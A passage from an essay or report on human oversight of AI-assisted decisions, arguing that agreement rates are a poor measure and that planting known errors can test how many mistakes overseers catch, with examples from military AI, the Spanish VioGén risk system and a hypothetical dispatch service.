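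Without a cap on decisions, an organisation may use all the time a machine saves to make more of them. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), an unnamed Pentagon official described AI as a way to identify and strike targets faster, while officials at US Special Operations Command emphasised freeing troops from routine work, and the same software could serve either purpose. Experiments suggest that people monitor machines less well when they have other tasks, but none described so far has tested whether a cap on decisions reduces errors in a crisis.

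### Measuring how many errors people catch

The rate at which staff agree with a machine is a poor measure of oversight. An audit cited by the EDPS found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. To learn whether officers rejected the right recommendations, auditors need cases with known correct answers.

An organisation can test its overseers by planting errors for them to find. If they catch 29 out of 29, it can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 90% of similar errors in similar conditions. To show with the same confidence that they would catch at least 99%, they would have to catch 299 in a row. Few organisations could run that many realistic emergency drills, so claims of near-perfect oversight in a crisis will usually be impossible to verify. Overseers may also catch fewer errors in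 an emergency than in calm conditions, which is a reason to run some of the tests in drills with realistic time limits and workloads.

Airport screening and Anthropic's planted commands show that organisations can measure detection rates. Doing so would make them safer, but this is an inference, because they might ignore a bad result. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to find it too costly to require for every high-risk system. Regulators could begin with systems whose errors can kill. Test results would also help with the problem of proof, since a pattern over many cases can reveal what one decision cannot. In the dispatch example, the city could have learned from a test before adoption to expect 17 errors per 1,000 calls instead of five.
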